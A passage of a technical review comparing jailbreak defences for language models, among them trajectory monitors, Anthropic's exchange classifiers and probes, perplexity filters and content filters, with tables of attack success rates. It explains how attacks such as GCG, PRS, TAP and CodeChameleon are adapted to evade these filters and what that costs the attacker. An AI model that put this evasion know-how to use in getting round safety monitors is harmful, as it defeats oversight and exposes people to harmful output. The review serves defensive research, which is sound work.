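5. If the running score reaches a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer and asks a language model whether the prompt and the partial answer are safe. In the main tests, the protected model did this job itself.
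6. If the judge's verdict is "unsafe", the answer stops. Otherwise, the running score returns to zero and the answer continues.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and r̄ₜ jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. The running score rises through 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9, 6.7 and 7.4, so the judge is called at the sixth token. If r̄ₜ is 10 for only one token, the score reaches 2 and then decays.

The TrajGuard paper calls the method training-free because it does not train a neural network, but the method still depends on labelled harmful examples, so it is not a pure shift detector. The subtraction in step 2 is close to the contrastive score used for models that accept images and text.

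They tested TrajGuard on four models with 100 harmful requests, each under 12 kinds of attack, and report an average defence rate of 95%. The defence rate is one minus the attack success rate, which fell from about 65% with no defence to about 5% with TrajGuard. TrajGuard therefore stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The table gives the average success rates for five of the attacks. Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier that the researchers used only on prompts.

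| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 64% | 4% | 1% |
| ActorAttack (several turns of conversation) | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 78% | 34% | 14% |
| Cipher | 29% | 19% | 14% |

TrajGuard's advantage was largest on the conversations and the nested fiction, where the prompt shows few signs of harm. Liu and colleagues explain the result on ciphers by saying that the model must decode a request before answering it, which brings the harmful meaning into its hidden states. Llama Guard 3, which also checked only the prompts, did not lower the success rate of cipher attacks on any of the four models.

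The comparison doesn't show how much the trajectories contribute, because TrajGuard's judge read the answer and the rival classifiers did not. Running Qwen3Guard on the answers as well would have been a fairer test.

TrajGuard interrupted most kinds of attack after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 tokens to interrupt DeepInception. With answers limited to 128 tokens, a user of a system that displays text immediately could have read two thirds of a full-length DeepInception answer before it stopped. On Vicuna, TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 42.8 for Qwen3Guard.

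TrajGuard's false positive rate depends heavily on its judge. With the judge, it raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points on XSTest's alarming but harmless questions, 37% of which Vicuna already refused, and did not raise them on ordinary instructions. Without the judge, it flagged 18.4% of these harmless prompts, even though the researchers had set the threshold to flag at most 0.5% of another collection of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that thresholds did not carry over between Dolly and ToxicChat.

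When the researchers removed the trajectory monitor and called the judge every 40 tokens instead, the false positive rate stayed the same, but the average delay per answer rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. This suggests that the trajectory monitor mainly saves time, because it determines when the judge is called, and that the judge keeps the false positive rate low.

The number of high scores in a row required before calling the judge also matters. On Vicuna, calling the judge after a single high score lowered the attack success rate from 5% to 2%, but false positives rose by 8.9 points instead of 1.5. Waiting for five in a row raised the attack success rate to 10% and limited the rise in false positives to 0.8 points.

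On the larger Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate was again about 5%, so the method does not seem to be limited to small models. Nobody has shown that it withstands an adaptive attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and the defence could in theory make the trajectory look harmless.

### Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They are safety classifiers rather than shift detectors, and one reads the prompt while another reads the answer.

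The training data come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate them, paraphrase them, and wrap them in known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless text from other sources. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new data.

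The output classifier is a language model with an added component that estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, generation stops. Training the classifier is difficult because each label applies to a whole answer, so an answer that becomes harmful in its tenth sentence is labeled "harmful" from the first word.

Sharma and colleagues handle this by gradually changing the training objective. Early on, the estimate at each token has to match the label by itself. Later, the highest estimate so far has to match it, which reflects how the system works, since one high estimate is enough to end the answer. Starting with the highest estimate can make training unstable, because each answer then provides a learning signal at only one token.

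The researchers tested two versions of the system. The first was a prototype that 405 people were invited to attack for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. No reported attack got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for real use.

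The second version, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. It reduced the success rate from 86% to below 5% on types of jailbreak that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

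These results come from a fixed set of attacks, not from people looking for weaknesses in the second version, which has low refusal rates. The thousands of hours of attacks on the prototype are therefore only indirect evidence about that version.

In a further test, the researchers reran a random tenth of the prompts from the attack programme on several versions of the system. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier thus stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

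### Judging the answer in the context of the prompt

Separate input and output classifiers can both miss the same attack. An attacker can break a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through harmless material such as computer code, and have the model put them together. The input classifier may not recognise the request, and if the attacker also asks for an answer in code words, the output classifier may not recognise the answer. In the 2025 design, the input classifier was supposed to prevent this by blocking attempts to set up code words, but it did not always block them.

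In January 2026, Anthropic's successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then repeatedly checks the prompt together with everything the model has written so far. This helps with requests scattered in pieces, because the model often has to reassemble them visibly before answering. It also makes code words easier to interpret.

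Cunningham and colleagues applied their existing input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to whole exchanges, so they did not have to train a new one. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the old pair of input and output classifiers, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

Paid attackers made 695,000 attempts against the pair and found 13 serious weaknesses, compared with 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. A weakness counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The exchange classifier's rate per attempt was slightly less than half the pair's, but the numbers are too small to prove an improvement. If both systems were equally weak, a result this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four.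 The systems also protected different models, although the researchers doubt this had much effect.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight classifier in front of the compute-intensive one. The first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check, not a refusal, so its threshold can be low.

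The first stage in their initial version used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the second uses 3 units on a tenth of exchanges, or 0.3 on average. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the 1.3-unit total, compared with 3 units for running the second stage on every exchange. Any further large reduction had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

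A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. It multiplies each number in the protected model's hidden states by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. For a protected model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

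A probe that runs during generation has the same labelling problem as the output classifier. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. The researchers avoid this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z, where z is its harm score averaged over 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training therefore puts almost no penalty on a low score for the harmless opening, but heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless answer.

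They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the separate classifier made rather different errors, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Two separate classifiers made more similar errors, so combining them helped less.

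The final system uses the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the separate classifier also runs, and the system decides by a weighted sum:

z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For a month starting in December 2025, the researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. Out of every million requests, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500. Some of those 500 may have been real attempts at misuse, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

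The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

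The reduction in compute is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain, because even the difference between the first and last rows would have about a 15% chance of arising if the two systems were equally weak. The researchers also changed four of the eight questions and raised the rewards before testing the last two systems, so the attempts are not fully comparable.

No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak, as with the final system, is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

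The exchange classifier and its two successors are also safety classifiers. They can keep refusals low partly because they cover only a few dangerous subjects, whereas a shift detector has to flag unusual text on any subject.

### A response-aware detector for unusual prompts

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025, Findings of EMNLP) uses the model's answer to decide whether a prompt is out of distribution, because some prompts are ambiguous by themselves. For example, a question about killing a child may concern violence or a child process in an operating system, and the answer usually makes clear which.

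PROOD needs no real examples of attacks. The user supplies a label such as "harmful or illegal", and LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that do not. Each prompt must include a random word from a list of 1,000 common words to keep the prompts varied. The model then answers all the prompts. PROOD embeds each prompt and its answer, and joins the two embeddings into a single vector Z.

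It fits one multivariate bell curve to the vectors that match the label and another to the rest. For a new exchange, it computes

Λ(Z) = log p₊(Z) − log p₋(Z),

where p₊ is the density under the first curve and p₋ the density under the second. This is a log likelihood ratio between two classes of invented examples, so PROOD is not a pure shift detector, although it addresses the same task.

PROOD has only 400 examples, too few to estimate the covariance between every pair of coordinates, which would take more than eight million numbers. It keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and the answer. A version that tried to estimate all the covariances had an F1 score of zero. The F1 score gives equal weight to the share of abnormal prompts caught and the share of flags that are correct.

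PROOD can also run during generation. It recomputes Λ after each token and classifies the exchange once one class is about 99 times as probable as the other. If this does not happen within 20 tokens, it treats the exchange as normal.

Tint compared PROOD with COOD, a detector that reads only the prompt. One benchmark, TrustLLM, contains questions that a model cannot answer without outside tools, such as today's weather. The results were:

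| Benchmark | COOD, F1 | PROOD, F1 | COOD, AUROC | PROOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | 0.943 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| AdvBench | 0.871 | 0.934 | 0.821 | 0.979 |
| OR-Bench | 0.891 | 0.927 | not reported | not reported |

PROOD scored better on all three. OR-Bench is again the fairest test, because the normal prompts for AdvBench and TrustLLM all came from a separate collection of instructions.

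Some of the figures Tint reports for competing methods cannot be right. It reports that COOD had a false positive rate of 7.8% on AdvBench while catching 95% of attacks. Such a detector must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.876, because it catches at least 95% of attacks at every looser threshold, but the reported AUROC is 0.821. The figures for another method, based on the angle between embeddings, conflict in the same way.

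The paper also does not test PROOD on prompts alone, which would show directly how much the answers help. The closest comparison is a version that replaces the bell curves with COOD's scoring formula. It had an F1 score of 0.922 on AdvBench, compared with 0.871 for COOD. If this version used the joined vectors, as its description suggests, most of PROOD's gain over COOD came from the answers rather than the bell curves.

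### What the answer can add

Whether the model's answer contains new information depends on how the test defines an attack. In many tests, a prompt counts as an attack if it came from a collection of attacks, whatever the model answered. As before, a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that an attacker and a benign user send the prompt x. Let m(r | x) be the probability that the model answers x with r.

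The model receives only the prompt, not the name of the collection it came from. If the same model answers both kinds of prompt with the same settings, m(r | x) is therefore the same for both. The likelihood ratio for the prompt and answer together is

a(x) · m(r | x) / (b(x) · m(r | x)) = a(x)/b(x).

The answer cancels out, so a detector with the exact a and b would gain nothing from reading the answer along with the prompt. Reading only the answer would not improve such a detector either, and would usually make it worse, because different prompts can lead to the same answer.

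The cancellation fails if the benign and attack answers come from different sources. If the benign answers came from a human-written dataset and the attack answers from the protected model, a joint detector could score well by recognising the model's style, without learning anything about attacks.

Real detectors do not have access to a and b, so the answer can help them even when it adds no information in principle. For example, a prompt written in a cipher fully determines the meaning of the request, but a small embedding model may represent it as meaningless characters. The protected model has far more capacity and may decode the request to answer it. The meaning is then available in its answer, or in its hidden states while answering, in a form a simple detector can use. TrajGuard's results on ciphers fit this explanation.

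A refusal can be just as useful to a detector. When a safety-trained model refuses a prompt, a joint detector only has to recognise the refusal to classify the prompt as probably harmful. This may explain part of PROOD's success on AdvBench, whose requests are mostly plain enough for a safety-trained model to refuse. Such detections can help identify attackers, but they don't prevent harm because the model has already refused.

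Reading the answer helps when the task is to detect exchanges that resulted in harm, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Suppose an attacker sends one jailbreak 1,000 times, and it works 300 times. A detector that reads only the prompt has to treat all 1,000 attempts alike, so it either misses all 300 harmful answers or also flags the 700 refusals. A detector that reads the answers can flag only the 300 harmful ones.

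After reading only this prompt, a monitor has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether harm resulted, and reading the answer can reduce this to zero. The monitor may still need the prompt to understand the answer, as with code words, so reading both can be more informative than reading either alone.

### When adding more data makes a detector worse

The argument that the answer cancels out applies to likelihood ratios. A pure shift detector has no a(x) to divide by, so it scores an exchange by its probability in normal use, b(x) · m(r | x), and nothing cancels. Its surprise score is the prompt's surprise plus the answer's. If answers to attacks are about as predictable as other answers, the answer's surprise only adds noise.

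For example, suppose attack prompts average 20 nats more surprise than benign ones, with a standard deviation of 10 nats in both groups. If both follow a bell curve, the AUROC is 0.92. Now suppose the surprise of the answers has the same average in both groups, has a standard deviation of 30 nats, and is independent of the prompt's surprise. Adding the answer's surprise to the score lowers the AUROC to 0.67, even though the detector's probabilities for normal exchanges are exactly right.

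An experiment on images shows that modeling two kinds of data jointly can also fail in practice. In *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Gasimov (2026) compared two shift detectors for altered pictures of traffic signs. Both used Glow, the model that had assigned higher probability to house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. One detector learned the density of clean images, and the other learned the joint density of clean images and the features that a sign classifier's first layer computed from them.

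The features correspond loosely to a language model's answer, since both come from the system under attack. They are calculated directly from the image, so in principle they add no information. The thesis tested six classifiers and three kinds of attack on four collections of signs. The averages below are calculated from its results:

| Collection | Average AUROC, image only | Average AUROC, image and features | Comparisons won by the joint model |
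|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (Germany) | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0 of 18 |
| LISA (United States) | 0.973 | 0.977 | 15 of 18 |
| DFG (Slovenia) | 0.903 | 0.951 | 15 of 18 |
| Synset (computer-generated) | 0.974 | 0.984 | 9 of 18 |

On the German signs, the joint model did worse in every comparison. With one classifier, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.89. Gasimov concludes that the image-only detector is better in general, but the results with first-layer features do not support this, because the joint model did better in 39 of the 72 comparisons. The thesis reports that the joint model failed more consistently with features from deeper layers, detecting fewer attacks on all four collections.

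Gasimov's main explanation is that a successful attack makes the deeper features look normal. When an altered stop sign fools a classifier into reporting a speed limit, the deeper features resemble those of a real speed-limit sign. But an accurate joint model should still give a low density to a picture of one sign paired with the features of another. The explanation is therefore about what the model failed to learn, and does not show that combining the picture with its features is uninformative.

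The thesis also attributes the problem to the larger number of dimensions. An image has 3 colour channels, and the first-layer features add between 24 and 100 more, so the model has to learn a much more complicated distribution from the same number of pictures. The extra channels also slow down prediction. One prediction by the ResNet18 classifier took 0.62 milliseconds without a detector, 0.92 with the image-only detector and 10.98 with the joint one.

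## What staying close to natural language costs an attacker

A detector that attackers can evade may still be worth running if evading it makes them succeed less often, need more computing time or receive worse answers. This claim sounds most plausible for filters that flag improbable wording, because they should rule out optimised suffixes, which are often the most successful attacks. Testing it requires attackers who adapt to the detector.

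### A filter made from word pairs

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues ran such a test in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They wanted a score that stays the same whichever model is under attack, so they replaced the scoring model with a table of counts. The table records how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, called a bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and code. If C is the number of occurrences, the probability of a token after the one before it is

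P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) = C(wₙ₋₁, wₙ) / C(wₙ₋₁).

The researchers add one to each pair's count, so a pair that never occurs gets a tiny probability instead of zero.

The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes each window's perplexity from the probabilities of its seven pairs of adjacent tokens. The prompt passes only if every window has a perplexity below 38,276. Suppose a harmless sentence contains a misspelt name. Six pairs in the window have a probability of 1 in 500, and the pair with the name, which never occurred in the data, has a probability of 1 in 30 million. The window's perplexity is about 2,400, so the sentence passes.

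Boreiko and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of natural text would pass. About the same share of 27,630 ordinary instructions from another collection also passed. The filter caught all 95 GCG suffixes that they used to choose its settings. Counting sequences longer than pairs made the filter worse, because most longer sequences, natural or not, never occur even in a very large collection.

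A threshold of 38,276 is very lenient. The tokeniser has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token an equal chance would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. A window can therefore pass even if the table predicts it slightly worse than that model would.

Despite this leniency, the filter flags many prompts in some languages other than English. The researchers tested it on translations of 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Because the filter does not judge harm, these requests are a fair test of false alarms. The filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. The researchers call the rates relatively low for most of the simpler languages, but a service with German users could hardly accept 29%.

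### The price of getting past the filter

The researchers then ran five attacks on ten models, using the same 300 requests in English. GCG and PRS search for optimised suffixes, and PRS places its suffix inside a fixed template. AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR favour readable text. Every model had a system prompt with safety instructions, and the attackers had full knowledge of the filter. The average attack success rates were as follows:

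| Attack | No filter | Filter active, attack not adapted | Filter active, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The paper prints 9% for unadapted GCG with the filter active, but its ten results for individual models average just under 1%.

After adaptation, PRS's success rate fell by only seven percentage points and was still about six times PAIR's. Among these five attacks, an attacker who wanted the highest success rate would therefore still choose an optimised suffix over fluent text. Someone who tested only the published attacks would miss this and conclude that the filter had solved the problem of optimised suffixes.

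The results for individual models varied around these averages. Adapting PRS lowered its success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B and from 95% to 80% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Starling-7B, it stayed at 96%. Unadapted PRS suffixes for Llama-3.1-8B already contained more common token pairs than those for Llama-2-7B, which may explain why adapting them lowered their success rate so little. The researchers suspect that the newer model's developers had trained it against gibberish.

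The success rates depend on an automatic judge. Against human labels on 2,000 answers, it missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 4% of the failures as successes. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but the same judge was used with and without the filter, so the small loss from adaptation is probably real.

To measure computing cost, Boreiko and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to find a PRS jailbreak for Llama-2-7B. This test used 50 requests. They also adapted PRS to windowed filters in which Llama-2-7B scores its own prompts:

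| Filter | Attack success rate | Median operations per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Word-pair filter | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Windowed filter using Llama-2-7B | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Dividing the number of operations by the success rate gives a rough estimate of the computation needed per harmful answer. The word-pair filter multiplies this by about 2.2, and the Llama-2-7B filter multiplies it by about 10, but the absolute amount remains small. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for one data-centre processor, the median attack takes about 6 minutes with no filter, 9 minutes with the word-pair filter and 39 minutes with the Llama-2-7B filter.

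The researchers argue that the more compute-intensive filter creates a false sense of security. Adapted attacks succeeded as often against it as against the word-pair filter. They needed more computation because a large model had to run on every candidate, not because text that passes was harder to find. A defender who counts this extra computation as protection may overestimate it. An academic group with a fixed computing budget may report that a filter is robust when its search ended too early, and a better-funded attacker could keep searching.

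Attackers can also reuse the results of a search. Suffixes that the researchers found on Llama-2-7B often worked on much larger models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, without a new search. The operation count omits ready-made attacks, since copying a working jailbreak from a website requires no search. Boreiko and colleagues consider such copies less valuable because developers are likely to block them in newer models.

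A stricter threshold reduces the attacker's success rate much more. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. The defender would then have to reject about one in twenty pieces of normal text, and possibly a larger share of long prompts, which contain more windows. The researchers think a better adapted attack might exist, so 25% is not an upper limit on attackers' success at this threshold.

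### Passing text that is still gibberish

In the five-step argument, an attack that gets past the detector must lie in the region the detector accepts. The word-pair filter shows that text in this region may not resemble natural language. For PRS on Llama-2-7B, adaptation reduced the suffixes' median word-pair perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. The adapted suffixes use more common tokens and contain more recognisable English words, but they are still disconnected fragments that no person would write.

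Llama-2-7B's probabilities confirm this. The suffixes' median perplexity in eight-token windows fell from 784,487 to 56,338, still more than ten times the threshold of 5,000 that the researchers chose for the windowed filter using that model. That filter would probably have caught many of the suffixes that passed the word-pair filter. However, PRS also reached a 62% success rate when the researchers adapted it to the stronger filter, so a defender gains little by changing filters once the attacker knows about the change.

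This weakens the claim about how much an attacker loses by staying close to natural language. The experiment measures the loss from having to score below a threshold on token pairs, which is little evidence of the loss from having to write like a person. If an attack had to be fluent, optimised suffixes might lose far more than seven points. But a defender can impose that requirement only with a detector that accepts natural language and little else, and a threshold strict enough to come close would also reject many harmless prompts.

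### Purple as a test case

Experiments on jailbreaks have to decide which answers are harmful, and judges disagree. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided this difficulty in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* by defining an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

Banning one word from a model's answers is absurd as a safety policy but useful as a test. A jailbreak defence can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it doesn't enforce the definition. With a one-word ban, the definition is perfect and a simple text search replaces the judge, so any successful attack must be a failure of enforcement rather than the result of a vague policy or a mistaken label. A defence that cannot block one word is unlikely to do better with a complicated idea such as dangerous advice.

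The researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", on subjects from science to fairy tales, and trained three models to avoid it. On 285 questions kept for testing, the models never said the word. With an optimised suffix added to the questions, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

Adding a perplexity filter seemed to solve the problem. Ordinary suffix attacks had higher perplexities than every natural question, so the filter separated the two groups perfectly and the combined defence succeeded in 100% of cases. After the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter, the defence succeeded this often:

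| Model | Ordinary suffixes | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 24.2% |

The adapted prompts fell below the threshold, and nearly all of them had a lower perplexity than any natural question. A two-sided test of the kind Nalisnick and colleagues proposed could flag such prompts, because a perplexity below that of every natural question is also abnormal. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no classifier based on perplexity and length could stop their attack. However, an attacker who knew about the two-sided test would aim for the middle of the normal range, which would probably be easy because the prompts already score so far below it.

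The filter in this experiment averaged over the whole prompt, a weakness that windowed filters were meant to correct. The result therefore shows that having to evade a whole-prompt filter hinders an attacker very little. Later results from Boreiko and colleagues are better evidence about windowed filters, and they show that evading those hinders an attacker moderately.

An output filter did much better. A program that withholds any answer containing "purple" cannot fail under this definition, however strange the prompt is or however the attacker adapts, because it checks for the word the attack must produce. Real output monitors lack this advantage because no text search can recognise harm. Kim and colleagues show how much the definition matters by using HarmBench's own judge, the same kind of classifier that scores many jailbreak experiments, as an output filter. It rejected 64.3% of a model's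 answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

### Content filters on prompts and answers

Filters designed to detect harm could constrain attackers in a different way, because an attacker can change the wording of a request more easily than its purpose. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six such filters on seven models and ten attacks. Its 417 harmful prompts cover ten categories, and each has a benign counterpart on the same topic. None of the six filters is a pure shift detector. They include OpenAI's moderation service, the safety classifier LlamaGuard, and o3, a general reasoning model that the researchers asked whether each text was harmful. GradSafe checks only prompts, using a model's gradients for them, while the other five also check answers.

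For each filter, the table gives the share of attacks on Mistral-7B that it never flagged and the share of benign prompts that it flagged. TAP, like PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request repeatedly. CodeChameleon hides an encoded request in a programming task. The paper calls PRS "Adaptive", but nobody had adapted it to these filters.

| Filter | Benign prompts flagged | TAP missed | PRS missed | CodeChameleon missed |
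|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 28% | 0% | 64% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| o3 | 14% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Xin and colleagues report that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard makes this almost trivially true, because it also flagged every benign prompt. The results for o3 are more convincing. It missed at most 9% of any attack on any model, but it also flagged 14% of the benign prompts, and a service that refused so many harmless questions on sensitive topics would annoy its users. o3's false positive rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower, because the benign prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones. Some labels are also debatable. For example, the benign set includes a request for instructions on accessing a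 cash machine remotely.

The shares of missed attacks include attempts that the model refused, so they are not attack success rates. A refusal usually contains nothing for an output filter to flag, which probably explains why more attacks went undetected on Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, which refuse more often. Xin and colleagues suggest instead that successful attacks on these models are stealthier. Some of their figures also conflict. PromptGuard flagged 99% of PAIR prompts sent to GPT-4o, so at most 1% could have passed, but the paper's table lists 29%.

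The paper also reports that some attacks evade detection but succeed less often. On Vicuna, OpenAI's filter missed 81% of CodeChameleon's attempts, but only 12% of attempts drew a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, however, 71% of attempts succeeded and the same filter missed 41%, so at least 12% must have both succeeded and evaded the filter. The trade-off therefore depends on the model, and a more capable one may handle a disguised request with little difficulty.

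All of these attacks came from earlier work, and nobody had aimed them at the filters. In a smaller test, the researchers made TAP take the verdict of OpenAI's moderation filter into account while attacking Mistral-7B:

| | Attack success rate | Average rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TAP, no filter | 97.6% | 2.03 |
| Ordinary TAP, filter active | 28.4% | 2.03 |
| Filter-aware TAP, filter active | 88.3% | 3.42 |

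The filter stops most attacks when the attacker ignores it, but when the attacker takes it into account, the success rate falls by about nine percentage points and the attack needs 1.4 more rounds. The rounds needed per successful attack rise from about 2.1 to 3.9, a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2.2 for the word-pair filter. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. This was only one attack on one model with one filter, and o3 might have been harder to evade.

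The comparison also casts doubt on whether PAIR's low success rate shows how much fluency weakens an attack. Boreiko and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded in 19% of attempts on Vicuna-13B, while Xin and colleagues report 73% on the smaller Vicuna-7B and 94% on Mistral-7B. The two groups used different judges and attack settings. Readable attacks can evidently be very strong in a favourable setup.

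### Whether evasion weakens the answer

An attack might also lower the quality of the answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) introduced this idea and a way to measure it. The accuracy of a harmful answer is hard to judge, so the researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers. The correct answers were known, so any loss of accuracy was easy to measure. They found widespread evidence that attacks that got past the refusals also made the models less useful.

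Newer models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with five biology benchmarks. The loss shrank as the models became more capable, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all of the attacks. The paper therefore advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks weakening a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. It covers one family of models and uses harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous ones, but the trend suggests that the loss may not persist.

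Cunningham and colleagues found much larger losses on an older model, Claude Opus 4, when they tested two attacks that disguise its output. These results are compatible, since disguising an answer from a monitor is harder for the model than simply complying. So a monitor that forces attackers to disguise the answer may lower its quality in a way that a filter on the prompt does not, though this loss may also be smaller with more capable models.

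### Where evasion is hard

The effort needed to evade detection varies most among detectors that read a model's internal states. HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's hidden states with a direction associated with refusal, was very easy to evade. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacks adapted to it both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection in 78% of attempts on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna. RTV, which Derya and Sunar built after breaking JBShield, is the strongest sign in this group that evasion can take a lot of effort.

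RTV and HiddenDetect both use the refusal direction, so the choice of signal does not explain the difference between them. HiddenDetect reduces the comparison to a single score, which an attacker can lower while also suppressing refusal. With RTV, those two aims conflict. Derya and Sunar explicitly reject the number of measurements as the explanation, because attackers have beaten Mahalanobis detectors that use thousands of dimensions. If they are right, evasion is hard when the detector measures something the attack needs to change, and easy when the attacker can alter what the detector measures without weakening the attack. Researchers who did not design RTV still need to confirm its result.

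These tests also assume the attacker can compute gradients through the model and the detector. Keeping both secret makes the search harder, though suffixes found on open models can still transfer.

The same reasoning explains why perplexity filters hinder attackers so little. Improbable wording is a by-product of an unconstrained search, and the attack does not depend on it. An attacker can remove enough of it to pass a windowed filter with a lenient threshold, using roughly twice the computation. A strict threshold hinders the attacker much more, but it also blocks some harmless users' prompts. A fluent attack has no improbable wording to remove. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, 346 successful jailbreaks passed a perplexity detector that none of the attackers had tried to evade.

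A monitor that reads the answer, by contrast, can make attacks harder even when the attacker rewords the prompt. The best evidence for this is the paid testing of Anthropic's exchange classifiers, but those classifiers make attacks harder by recognising harm rather than by forcing attackers to write naturally.

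## Why fluent attacks pass as normal text

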